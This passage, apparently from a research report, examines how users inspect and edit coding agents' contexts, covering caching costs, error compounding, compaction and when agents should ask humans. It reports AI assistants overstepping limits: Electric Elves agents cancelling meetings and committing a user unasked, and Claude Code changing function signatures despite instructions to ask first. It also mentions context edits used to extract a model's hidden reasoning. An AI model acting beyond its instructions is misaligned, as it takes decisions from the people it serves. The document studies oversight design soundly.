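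As of 9 November, the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August, according to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*. The check is meant to stop distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's output. A user could edit the text before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic accepts that such edits also have legitimate uses but says the technique is common in large-scale copying.

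Claude Code users don't need to do anything, because the product manages the thinking blocks. A developer who builds a harness with a delete button must handle the check. Anthropic's developer page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, covers the closest case, which is removing secrets or text injected by an attacker. The developer should remove both the text and every thinking block after its first appearance, and the model then continues without that reasoning.

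In the date bug, removing the agent's private reasoning would make the deletion more thorough, because that reasoning probably repeats the claim about local time and the user can neither read nor correct it. But the agent would also lose whatever it had worked out about the source files and might have to do that work again. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

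When Anthropic's servers automatically clear old tool results, the thinking blocks remain valid, so reasoning based on a cleared document can stay in the context after the document is gone. The harness also keeps its own full copy of the history, and a context display that reads from that copy would still show the document.

### What an edit costs

A model's internal results for each token depend on all the text before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the results for that opening and reuse them. This is called prompt caching, and it makes long agent sessions affordable. If a user edits the middle of the context, the stored results from that point on can't be reused.

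On 9 November 2026, Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortieth of the input price. Storing new text in the cache costs extra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices of $10 per million tokens for five minutes of storage and $16 for an hour.

In the date bug example, the system prompt, tools and instruction file come before the specification and total 17,000 tokens. The source files and test output come after it and total 40,000. The table shows the input cost of the next step, excluding any new tool output.

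| Next step | Tokens read from the cache | Tokens processed again | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60,000 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Correction added at the end | 60,000 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Specification deleted, nothing stored | 17,000 | 40,000 | $0.32 |
| Specification deleted, stored for five minutes | 17,000 | 40,000 | $0.40 |
| Specification deleted, stored for an hour | 17,000 | 40,000 | $0.64 |

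The 40-cent figure is the most realistic for a harness with default settings, because an agent about to take many more steps needs the new text in the cache. It is also a best case, because the servers look for stored text at most 20 blocks back from each point that the harness has marked in the request. If they miss the stored opening, they process all 57,000 tokens again, for $0.57.

The reason to delete the specification is that it is false, and deleting it can prevent a wrong fix. The deletion costs forty cents, less than most developers are paid for a minute of work. It makes no sense as a way to save money, because each later step is cheaper by only 3,000 cached tokens, or $0.0006, and the user would need about 650 more steps to recover the cost.

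The cost grows with the length of the context. A deletion near the start of an 800,000-token session would cost about $8 at the five-minute rate. But if the user pauses for longer than the cache lasts, the next request has to process the whole context again, whether or not the user has deleted anything. After such a break, that request costs $0.57 if the user deletes the specification and $0.60 if it stays in.

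Rewinding to the original request costs about as much as deletion. The 17,000-token opening may still be in the cache, and if the agent reads the same source files and runs the same tests, it adds the same 40,000 tokens for $0.40. The user also has to pay and wait for the model to rewrite its tool calls and code.

The prices, the check on reasoning, and a test feature that Anthropic launched on 2 November all favour adding text over changing it. The feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so the harness sends only new messages. A developer who follows these incentives will build an agent in which corrections go at the end of the context and the mistakes stay in place.

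### When people edited agents' messages

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people at Microsoft, all of whom had experience with language models. The test used a team of five agents, including one that planned, one that browsed the web and one that wrote code. The team had failed to answer two research questions, one of which was how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season.

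Six participants looked for the errors. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, although the logs were only 6,400 and 7,200 words long. The context in the date bug is more than six times as long. The participants described the errors no better with AGDebugger than with a version that had no resets, though five of the six preferred the full tool.

The other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. Two succeeded. Of the eight participants' 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, so they evidently valued it for more than getting the right answer. Several said it helped them understand why the agents failed.

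Some reasonable edits failed because the participant didn't know how an agent worked. For instance, the browsing agent could carry out only one action per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites achieved nothing. Other edits seemed to have no effect. After several attempts, one participant ended a message with an instruction in capital letters not to summarise the whole page.

Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit is less effective because the context still contains all the earlier text that conflicts with it. A user who types "dates are UTC" after 60,000 tokens would have the same problem. Two people are too few to establish this, and the agents were much weaker than current ones. The best system at the time scored about 35 per cent on the benchmark that supplied the questions.

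Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked. A model can give different answers to the same text, so a better or worse result after an edit may be due to chance. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. That is practical for someone debugging an agent, but a developer who wants a bug fixed will normally run it once and judge by the result.

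## Whether changing the context changes the agent's behaviour

Editing the context changes the text the model receives, but may not change the agent's behaviour. Results also vary by chance from run to run. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) gave a model the same 70 bug-fixing tasks twice, with identical text and the randomness setting at zero, and 6 of the 70 results changed. Experiments that repeat many tasks with one piece of text present, absent or altered give more reliable evidence than a single run.

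### A model's own mistakes

A model that has made mistakes earlier in a conversation tends to make more of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and made a chosen share of them wrong. At turn 100, they checked only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, not whether that total was right.

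The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the model added wrongly. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but also got worse as the errors increased. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns helped, but in this task a model needs only the latest total from the past, while a coding agent usually needs more.

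Small losses of accuracy matter in long tasks. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of a flawless run falls to s or below after H steps, where

H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up.

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), H is 69 steps if p is 0.99 but only 35 if p is 0.98. An old mistake that lowers p from 0.99 to 0.98 would therefore halve the length of task the model can manage. Real agents catch some of their errors, so the actual loss should be smaller.

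The effect also disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many coding agents now use models that reason before they act, so arithmetic errors in the history may do them little harm, though wrong assumptions seem harder to recover from.

### Correcting a conversation or starting again

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the pieces arrived one at a time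 than when the models received the complete instructions. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the splitting lost little information.

The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then build on it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Laban and colleagues suggest that their longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. Something similar happens in the date bug, where the agent's remark that "the specification confirms local time" reads like a settled fact.

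With two of the models, Laban and colleagues also tried to repair the conversations. These are the average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| The pieces, one per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The pieces, one per turn, then a last message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All the pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

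The last message resembles a correction added at the end of the context, and the new conversation resembles rewinding to the start and sending a better request. For GPT-4o, the last message recovered about half of the loss, while the new conversation recovered 94 per cent. This is the best available evidence for rewinding when an agent has gone wrong early. However, it comes from old models and from conversations that began with missing information, whereas the date bug begins with a false document.

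Newer models still have the weakness, but to a lesser degree. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on five models, with scores from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop in question answering, both with and without a search tool to supply documents.

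Shortening the context does not necessarily fully restore the performance a model loses in a multi-turn task. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a user asks for changes to a website over several turns, a tighter token limit raised one of Claude 4 Sonnet's scores from 42.0 to 47.8, compared with 76.1 in a single turn.

### Which replies to remove

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses this as an inequality. With U for the user's messages and A for the model's earlier replies, it holds that on average

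P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U).

The model is more likely to be right when it sees only what the user wrote. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and three turns later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. With its old reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP version, which caused a bug. Without the old reply, it wrote correct code.

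Li and colleagues tested the idea on 2,973 conversations. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Tasks that required calls to software functions gained 0.223, but code-writing tasks lost 0.133, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, got worse overall. The inequality therefore fails for code writing, which matters most here, probably because a request to change a function is harder to meet when the function is no longer in the context.

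In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also padded the replacements to the length of the original replies. The gain was almost the same, so it came from removing the content rather than shortening the text.

Li and colleagues then looked for the individual replies that had lowered the score. They took 237 conversations that had scored clearly worse than the one-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. In the average conversation, replacing the reply helped at 32 per cent of positions, made no difference at 58 per cent and did harm at 11 per cent. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because a conversation chosen for its bad result will sometimes do better on a second try. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 43 came out the same way in all three runs.

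The position of a reply was a poor predictor of its effect, and its distance from the final request was almost no help in predicting it. A user therefore can't delete the oldest or newest replies and expect an improvement, but has to read the replies and recognise the one that is wrong.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail, which is a reason to delete the failed attempt from the context. But clearing the context this way also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

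### When the files still contain the error

A chat consists only of text, but a coding agent also changes files and databases. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone edits the history but leaves those changes in place. In the first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up options and entering one in each square. The researchers saved 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from each point with four versions of the history, with the wrong value still in the grid each time.

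| History that the new model received | Share of target squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original | 50% |
| The original, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original, plus a truthful note that named the error and gave the right value | 66% |
| A rewritten one, in which the agent appeared to have entered the right value | 44% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, but the note helped, while the rewritten history left the model worse off than no edit. The note also said that something still needed fixing, whereas the rewritten history marked the job as done. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore can't yet say whether the harm came from the falsehood itself or from the impression that nothing remained to be done. Most runs also reached the 24-step limit, although the difference was already there after six steps.

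About three quarters of the note's benefit came from the square it named. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the right value kept most of the benefit, but a note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect. This suggests that telling an agent "dates are UTC" will help more than telling it "the specification is wrong".

The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. After an agent had changed a database, Pakhomov and colleagues showed the next model a message that the change had succeeded or one that it had failed. Independently of the message, they left the change in the database or took it out. The table shows how often the model completed the whole task:

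| | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Message reports success | 49% | 28% |
| Message reports failure | 38% | 45% |

Models did better when the message was true, whether it reported success or failure. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested, by the study's stricter standard. The false failure message also caused duplicate work. In tasks where the agent had already added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the message correctly reported success.

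The timing of an edit therefore matters. If the user deletes the outdated specification before the agent has written any code, the history and the files still agree. Once the agent has written the conversion to local time, removing or rewriting the record of that step makes the history disagree with the files, which is another reason to restore code and conversation together. If the code stays, it is safer to leave the record in place and add a truthful note.

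Mismatches also arise without editing. In 1,074 runs before the experiment, agents declared the grid task finished. In 393 of those runs, the grid held a wrong value even though the tool's reply had confirmed the entry, so a person who checked only the context would have seen a successful step.

The same problem could affect tools that rewrite history on request. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) presents a chat program in which the user can ask, for example, to change a question about 2021 to 2022 and update every later answer. A model then rewrites the whole conversation, including its own replies. The 17 participants rated the program higher than an ordinary chat for clarity and ease of use, and were more confident that it would follow their updated instructions. The study did not measure whether the answers were more accurate. Unlike a chat, a coding agent also changes files,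 so the same feature could leave a history that describes work the agent never did and make the user more likely to trust it.

### Removing text that is merely irrelevant

Most of a coding agent's context is true but has little to do with the bug it is fixing. Sam-Bodden tested how much of that context a model needs, using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The experiment covered the 70 usable cases in which the accepted fix changes at least two files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the right files in one of three forms and wrote a fix without running any tests.

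| What the model saw of each file | Issues resolved | Average context (tokens) | Context tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 19 of 70 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| The code to be changed, plus an outline of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Only the code to be changed | 25 of 70 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The shortened versions did as well as whole files with about a third of the tokens or less, but they had an unfair advantage because they showed the model where to make the change. Comparing the two shortened versions with each other is fairer, since both contained the same code to be changed. In that comparison, removing the outline did no measurable harm, because the difference of two issues is smaller than the variation between identical runs.

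So deleting irrelevant code probably does little harm, provided that the user knows which code is relevant. The test used the accepted fixes to identify the relevant code, and no one has those while the bug is still open. An agent that can run tests and reopen files might also respond differently from a model with a single attempt. The user's job is easier in the date bug, since they only need to know that one document is false.

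Replacing code with a summary was much riskier. Sam-Bodden tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 45 questions about how pieces of code behave. It answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from summaries of about 170 tokens. It made no difference whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a far smaller model had written the summaries. If a user summarises part of the context to save space, the agent will therefore probably need the original files again.

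### Adding an instruction, and losing one

Adding text helps most when it gives the model information it could not otherwise have. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) had an agent build charts and reports from public data. The user gave formatting rules in one session and left them out of the next. With no memory of the first session, the agent completed none of 12 tasks. It completed all 12 with a short saved specification, using about 3,900 input tokens, and 8 with the full history of the first session, using about 7,700.

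The first result is unsurprising, since an agent can't follow a rule it never received. The last is more interesting because the agent failed a third of the tasks even though the full history contained the rules. With only 12 tasks, the gap between 12 and 8 successes could be chance. Still, the results suggest that a short instruction file is no worse than a long record, and it is much easier for a person to check.

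Extra material can also help for a while and then get in the way. In *CodeNib*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of code passages likely to matter for each of 200 SWE-bench Verified issues, and withdrew them once the agent had opened its first source file. The agent resolved 79 issues this way, compared with 66 when it had to find everything itself. Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to the agent more often submitting a fix before its budget ran out. When given a general map of the codebase from the coding tool Aider instead, the agent resolved 56 issues, fewer than with no added material.

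Compaction can remove added text from the context without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose the user of the date program begins with "ask me before you change any stored data". Hours later, the context fills up and a model summarises the conversation. The summary covers the bug, the files and the tests, but leaves out this sentence. From the next step on, the model no longer receives the instruction, so it may run a script that converts the stored dates without asking. Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier research in which compaction silently dropped constraints of this kind, and the 12 failures in Pedada's test show how completely a rule can lose its effect once it is no longer in the context.

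The obvious precautions are to keep standing rules in the project's main instruction file, which survives compaction in Claude Code, and to have the harness block any action the agent must never take.

### When the agent manages its own context

Agents can also choose what to keep in their own context. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) introduces VISTA, a layer that divides the context into numbered blocks and shows the model a dashboard with the size, age and status of each. The model can move a block to an archive and leave a short description in its place. The archive keeps the exact text, so the model can read it again later.

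This worked well on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks such as sorting email. With the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, an ordinary agent solved 17 tasks, Claude Code 32 and VISTA 38. Much of the benefit came from the dashboard. Without it, the model could still archive and recover text, but it solved only 28 tasks. It also archived more often (255 times, compared with 69 with the dashboard) and went back to the archive less often (57 times, compared with 105). Models are bad at estimating how much text they hold. When Xu and colleagues hid the dashboard and asked four models to estimate the total, the typical error ranged from 43 to 84 per cent.

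A person would still have to check whether the text is true, because neither VISTA's dashboard nor Claude Code's breakdown by category shows this. In the date bug, the agent might archive the specification and leave the description "confirms that dates are in local time". The context would then contain the false claim but no longer the specification it describes.

Archiving makes this easier to check than ordinary compaction, because a person can compare each description with the original. With 69 archives in 75 tasks, there would be about one comparison per task, which is manageable. But the model can also permanently delete a block from its workspace, so a tool built for oversight should keep a copy of deleted blocks for the user. It should also show the descriptions as the agent writes them.

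### Behaviour that comes from training

Some of an agent's behaviour doesn't come from its context. If the user deletes the specification without replacing it, the model will still handle dates somehow, and may use whatever approach was common in its training code. In that case the user can at least add the missing fact to the context.

Other habits are harder to correct. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can ignore a correction sent as a system message directly after a tool result. This is a side effect of training them to resist hostile instructions in tool results. A user who read the context would see the correction, but they could not fix the problem by deleting an instruction to ignore it, because the context contains no such instruction.

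## How a system can decide when to ask the human

A user who inspects the context has to choose what to look at and when. The system could help by choosing when to ask the user a question. Each question is a handover, in which control over one decision passes to the human and then back to the agent. Researchers studied how to time handovers long before coding agents existed. Some worked on mixed initiative, where either the human or the machine may take the next step or raise a question. Others worked on adjustable autonomy, a system's ability to change mid-task how much it decides without a human.

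### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out the basic calculation, using the example of LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that turned emails into calendar appointments. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a message, it estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

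How good each choice is depends on what the user wants. Horvitz gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The values here are invented:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Leave asking aside for a moment. Let A stand for acting, G for the user having the goal, and p for the probability of G. The expected utility of acting is p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G), where ¬ means "not", and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at the threshold

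p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

The numerator is the harm from an unwanted action, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit of a wanted one. In the table, the harm and the benefit are both 0.6, so the threshold is 50 per cent, and LookOut should act whenever p is higher.

The threshold depends on the user's situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task, and lowering the utility of showing one from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold to 57 per cent. Someone in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help when help is wanted, and lowering the utility of that outcome from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the threshold to 40 per cent.

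Asking first is a middle option between acting and doing nothing, because it does less harm than an unwanted action but is worse than simply taking an action the user wants. Adding this option replaces the single threshold with two. With the values in the table, LookOut should do nothing below 17 per cent, ask between 17 and 83 per cent, and act above 83 per cent. Users could set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly.

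LookOut also limited the harm from a bad guess. If the user ignored a question, it withdrew the question after a while. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. A coding agent could similarly fix the parts of the date bug that don't depend on the time zone and leave the rest until it has an answer.

### When nobody answers

Horvitz's calculation gives an average value to asking in a single decision, but it doesn't cover what the system should do while it waits for an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe had this problem with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for their research group at the University of Southern California (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002). Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker.

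The first version of Friday learned from its user's choices when to decide alone and when to hand the decision to the user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues were left sitting in a meeting room when none came. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself.

That caused new problems. One Friday assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. A third assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

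Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of handovers, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H for giving the human control, A for letting the agent decide, and D for buying time, for example by postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask, and decide alone if there is no answer within five minutes". The expected utility of such a strategy is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt)·[Q_A − W(T)].

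P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t, and T is the time limit. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, treated here as constant, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

Suppose a coding agent asks the developer whether dates are in local time. The developer's answer is worth 60 points, the agent's own guess is worth 40, and each minute of waiting subtracts one point. There is a 70 per cent chance that the developer answers within five minutes, in which case the average wait is two minutes. Otherwise, the developer is at lunch and replies an hour after the question.

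| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 40 | 40.0 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 0 | 40.6 |
| Ask, then decide alone after five minutes | 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 35 | 51.1 |
| Ask, then do other work for half an hour before deciding | 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 46.3 | 54.5 |

The last row assumes that the agent loses two points by switching to other work and nothing by waiting after that, and that two thirds of the missing answers arrive in that half-hour. Asking and waiting is barely better than guessing, even though the developer's answer is worth 50% more than the agent's.

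No single strategy is best in every situation. An agent that has asked the human should take the decision back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the human decide. If waiting costs rise steadily and the human is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. In the Electric Elves office, costs accelerated because a room full of people was waiting. Even for a small meeting with the user at their desk, Scerri and colleagues calculated a utility of −277 for waiting indefinitely, 14.8 for deciding at once, and 41.9 for asking and then taking the decision back.

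The new version of Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when outcomes are uncertain. It also had a firm rule against postponing any meeting a fourth time. Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and the system monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, it postponed about half of their meetings, and it usually made at least half of those postponements without asking. Scerri and colleagues, who were among the users, reported that Friday did not repeat its worst mistakes. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late.

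When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday's plans included the most questions at intermediate penalties. A wrong guess does little harm when the penalty is small, and Friday can confidently leave the meeting where it is when the penalty is very large. So when an agent has a safe option it can take alone, higher stakes don't always call for more questions.

Scerri and colleagues assume that a user who answers is right. That assumption is reasonable when the system asks users whether they will be on time for their own meeting, but much less safe when it asks whether a specification is still current.

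### Four stages of automation

Systems also differ in which part of the work they hand over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The date bug divides up like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Where a person can step in |
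|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Opens the specification and the source files | Context display, context edit |
| Analysing it | Concludes that the stored dates are in local time | Visible reasoning |
| Deciding | Plans a conversion before grouping orders by day | Plan review |
| Acting | Applies the patch | Approval prompt |

If the context contains a false sentence, context inspection lets a person catch it at the first stage, before the agent uses it to draw a conclusion, make a plan and write a patch. An approval prompt involves the person only at the last stage, after the agent has taken those steps.

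Most products involve their users near the end of the process. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the security features of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions. None let users label data by how far the agent should trust it, although eight research papers had proposed ways to do so. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. These boundaries affect the first stage, but they control only access, so they wouldn't keep out the outdated specification, which is in a folder the agent has good reason to open.

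Wang and colleagues think that labelling has not been widely adopted because it requires people to reason about the origin of data in an unfamiliar way. A question about one document is much easier. Most developers who know the project can answer "The specification says that dates are in local time. Is that still true?" without a general theory of which data to trust.

The four stages help to locate a check, but they are a poor guide to how well people will perform it. In their reply to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017) answers in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. Either way, trials are needed to show whether people catch more errors at the first stage.

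### A rule for questions about the context

A question about an item in the context helps only if the item is wrong, the human notices, and noticing saves work. Let p be the chance that the item is wrong, q the chance that the human notices when asked, L the loss they then avoid, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is c + p(1 − q)L, because the errors that the human misses still do their damage. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

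p × q × L > c.

As an invented example, suppose that 2 per cent of the documents an agent reads are wrong in a way that matters, that each wrong one wastes 60 minutes of the developer's time, and that a question takes half a minute.

| Chance that the human notices | Expected gain per question | Cost per question | Net result of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.48 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes lost |
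| 90% | 1.08 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 58 minutes saved |

Asking is worthwhile only if the human notices more than about 42 per cent of the errors. Trials with developers, discussed later, show how often people notice silent defects. People will probably notice a smaller share as the questions multiply, because approval fatigue makes them read less carefully.

*Value of Information* (2026) presents a more general version for agents that talk to people. For each possible question, the agent calculates how much the answer would improve its best action, on average. It subtracts a penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of valuing information to decision theory from the 1950s and 1960s. People may reason similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when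 even their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with the best they could do with full information.

Much of this work concerns what the user wants, which the user generally knows. But the user may not know whether an old specification still applies, which is why the rule here needs q.

It also leaves out false alarms. A developer may reject a correct document, and the agent then has to work without it or do the job twice. If this takes an extra 20 minutes and happens with 3 per cent of correct documents, it adds 0.98 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.59 minutes to the average time spent on each question, bringing it to 1.09 minutes. Asking then saves no time even if the developer notices 90 per cent of the errors, so a developer who guesses when they don't know can cancel out the benefit.

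The best way to make questions worthwhile is to ask fewer of them, about better-chosen items. Suppose someone has rewritten the date code several times since the specification was last edited, and 10 per cent of documents with that kind of history are wrong. If the human has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the error, the expected gain is now 2.4 minutes, nearly five times the time the question takes. The harness can find such documents by comparing dates in the version history, without querying the model.

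The loss avoided, L, is largest if the system asks before the agent has written any code. But the agent can go wrong at any step of a long task, so one early question isn't enough.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to place checks in such tasks in *When Should Users Check?*. Horvitz's calculation doesn't cover this because it applies to single decisions. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, edited images and filled in spreadsheets. Participants typically checked the result, went back through the history to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that even though they could take control at any time, they were unsure when to look.

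Checking at intervals can take less time than checking after every step or only at the end. Suppose that a task has 30 steps of one minute each, that each step has a 2 per cent chance of an error, and that a check takes half a minute and always reveals the error. The agent then has to redo every step from the error onwards. The checks and repeated work together take 15.6 minutes with a check after every step, 9.8 minutes with a single check at the end, and 4.6 minutes with a check after every sixth step. Zhou and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind and tested it with 48 people, who finished their tasks 13.5 per cent faster with intermediate checks than with one check at the end. Thirty-nine of them preferred the intermediate checks.

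The date bug doesn't fit the assumption that a check reveals the error. A developer who checks the conversion code every six steps and finds it convincing each time wastes that time.

### Hedwig

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when to ask. They first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all of whom had at least eight years of programming experience and used coding agents every week. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, and nine about outdated or incorrect context. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

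Hedwig sorts the developer's wishes into two kinds. Its harness enforces hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder. Softer guidance and past corrections go into the context when they seem relevant to the task. Separately, a small statistical classifier scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, the type of change, earlier approvals and refusals, and the model's stated confidence in the action. In the published demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

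| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Proceeds, and lists the action in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Proceeds, and flags the action for later inspection |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

Hedwig's classifier adjusts its weights after every decision by the developer. Five approvals of changes to a utility file make the system less likely to ask about that file, while three refusals on an interface file make it more likely to ask about the interface file. The developer can inspect the thresholds and withdraw trust from one area without resetting everything else. This resembles Horvitz's two-threshold scheme, except that Hedwig's middle option is to go ahead and report, so the developer may learn of a change only after it is made.

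Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small changes to a Python program, which involved 11 write operations. They simulated a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig learned each developer's preferences from 20 invented decisions, replayed three times, while Claude Code received them in a CLAUDE.md file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked before four of the operations and that the permissive one would not want to be asked before any.

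| Agent | Simulated developer | Questions asked | Necessary questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code with CLAUDE.md | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Code without CLAUDE.md | Cautious | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None needed |
| Claude Code with CLAUDE.md | Permissive | 0 | None needed |

Claude Code made two changes to function signatures (the inputs a function accepts) without asking, despite instructions in its file to ask first. Hedwig asked every necessary question, but it also asked the permissive developer four needless ones. Shukla and colleagues estimate that a needless question takes the developer two seconds, which is enough time to press a key but hardly enough to judge a change to an interface.

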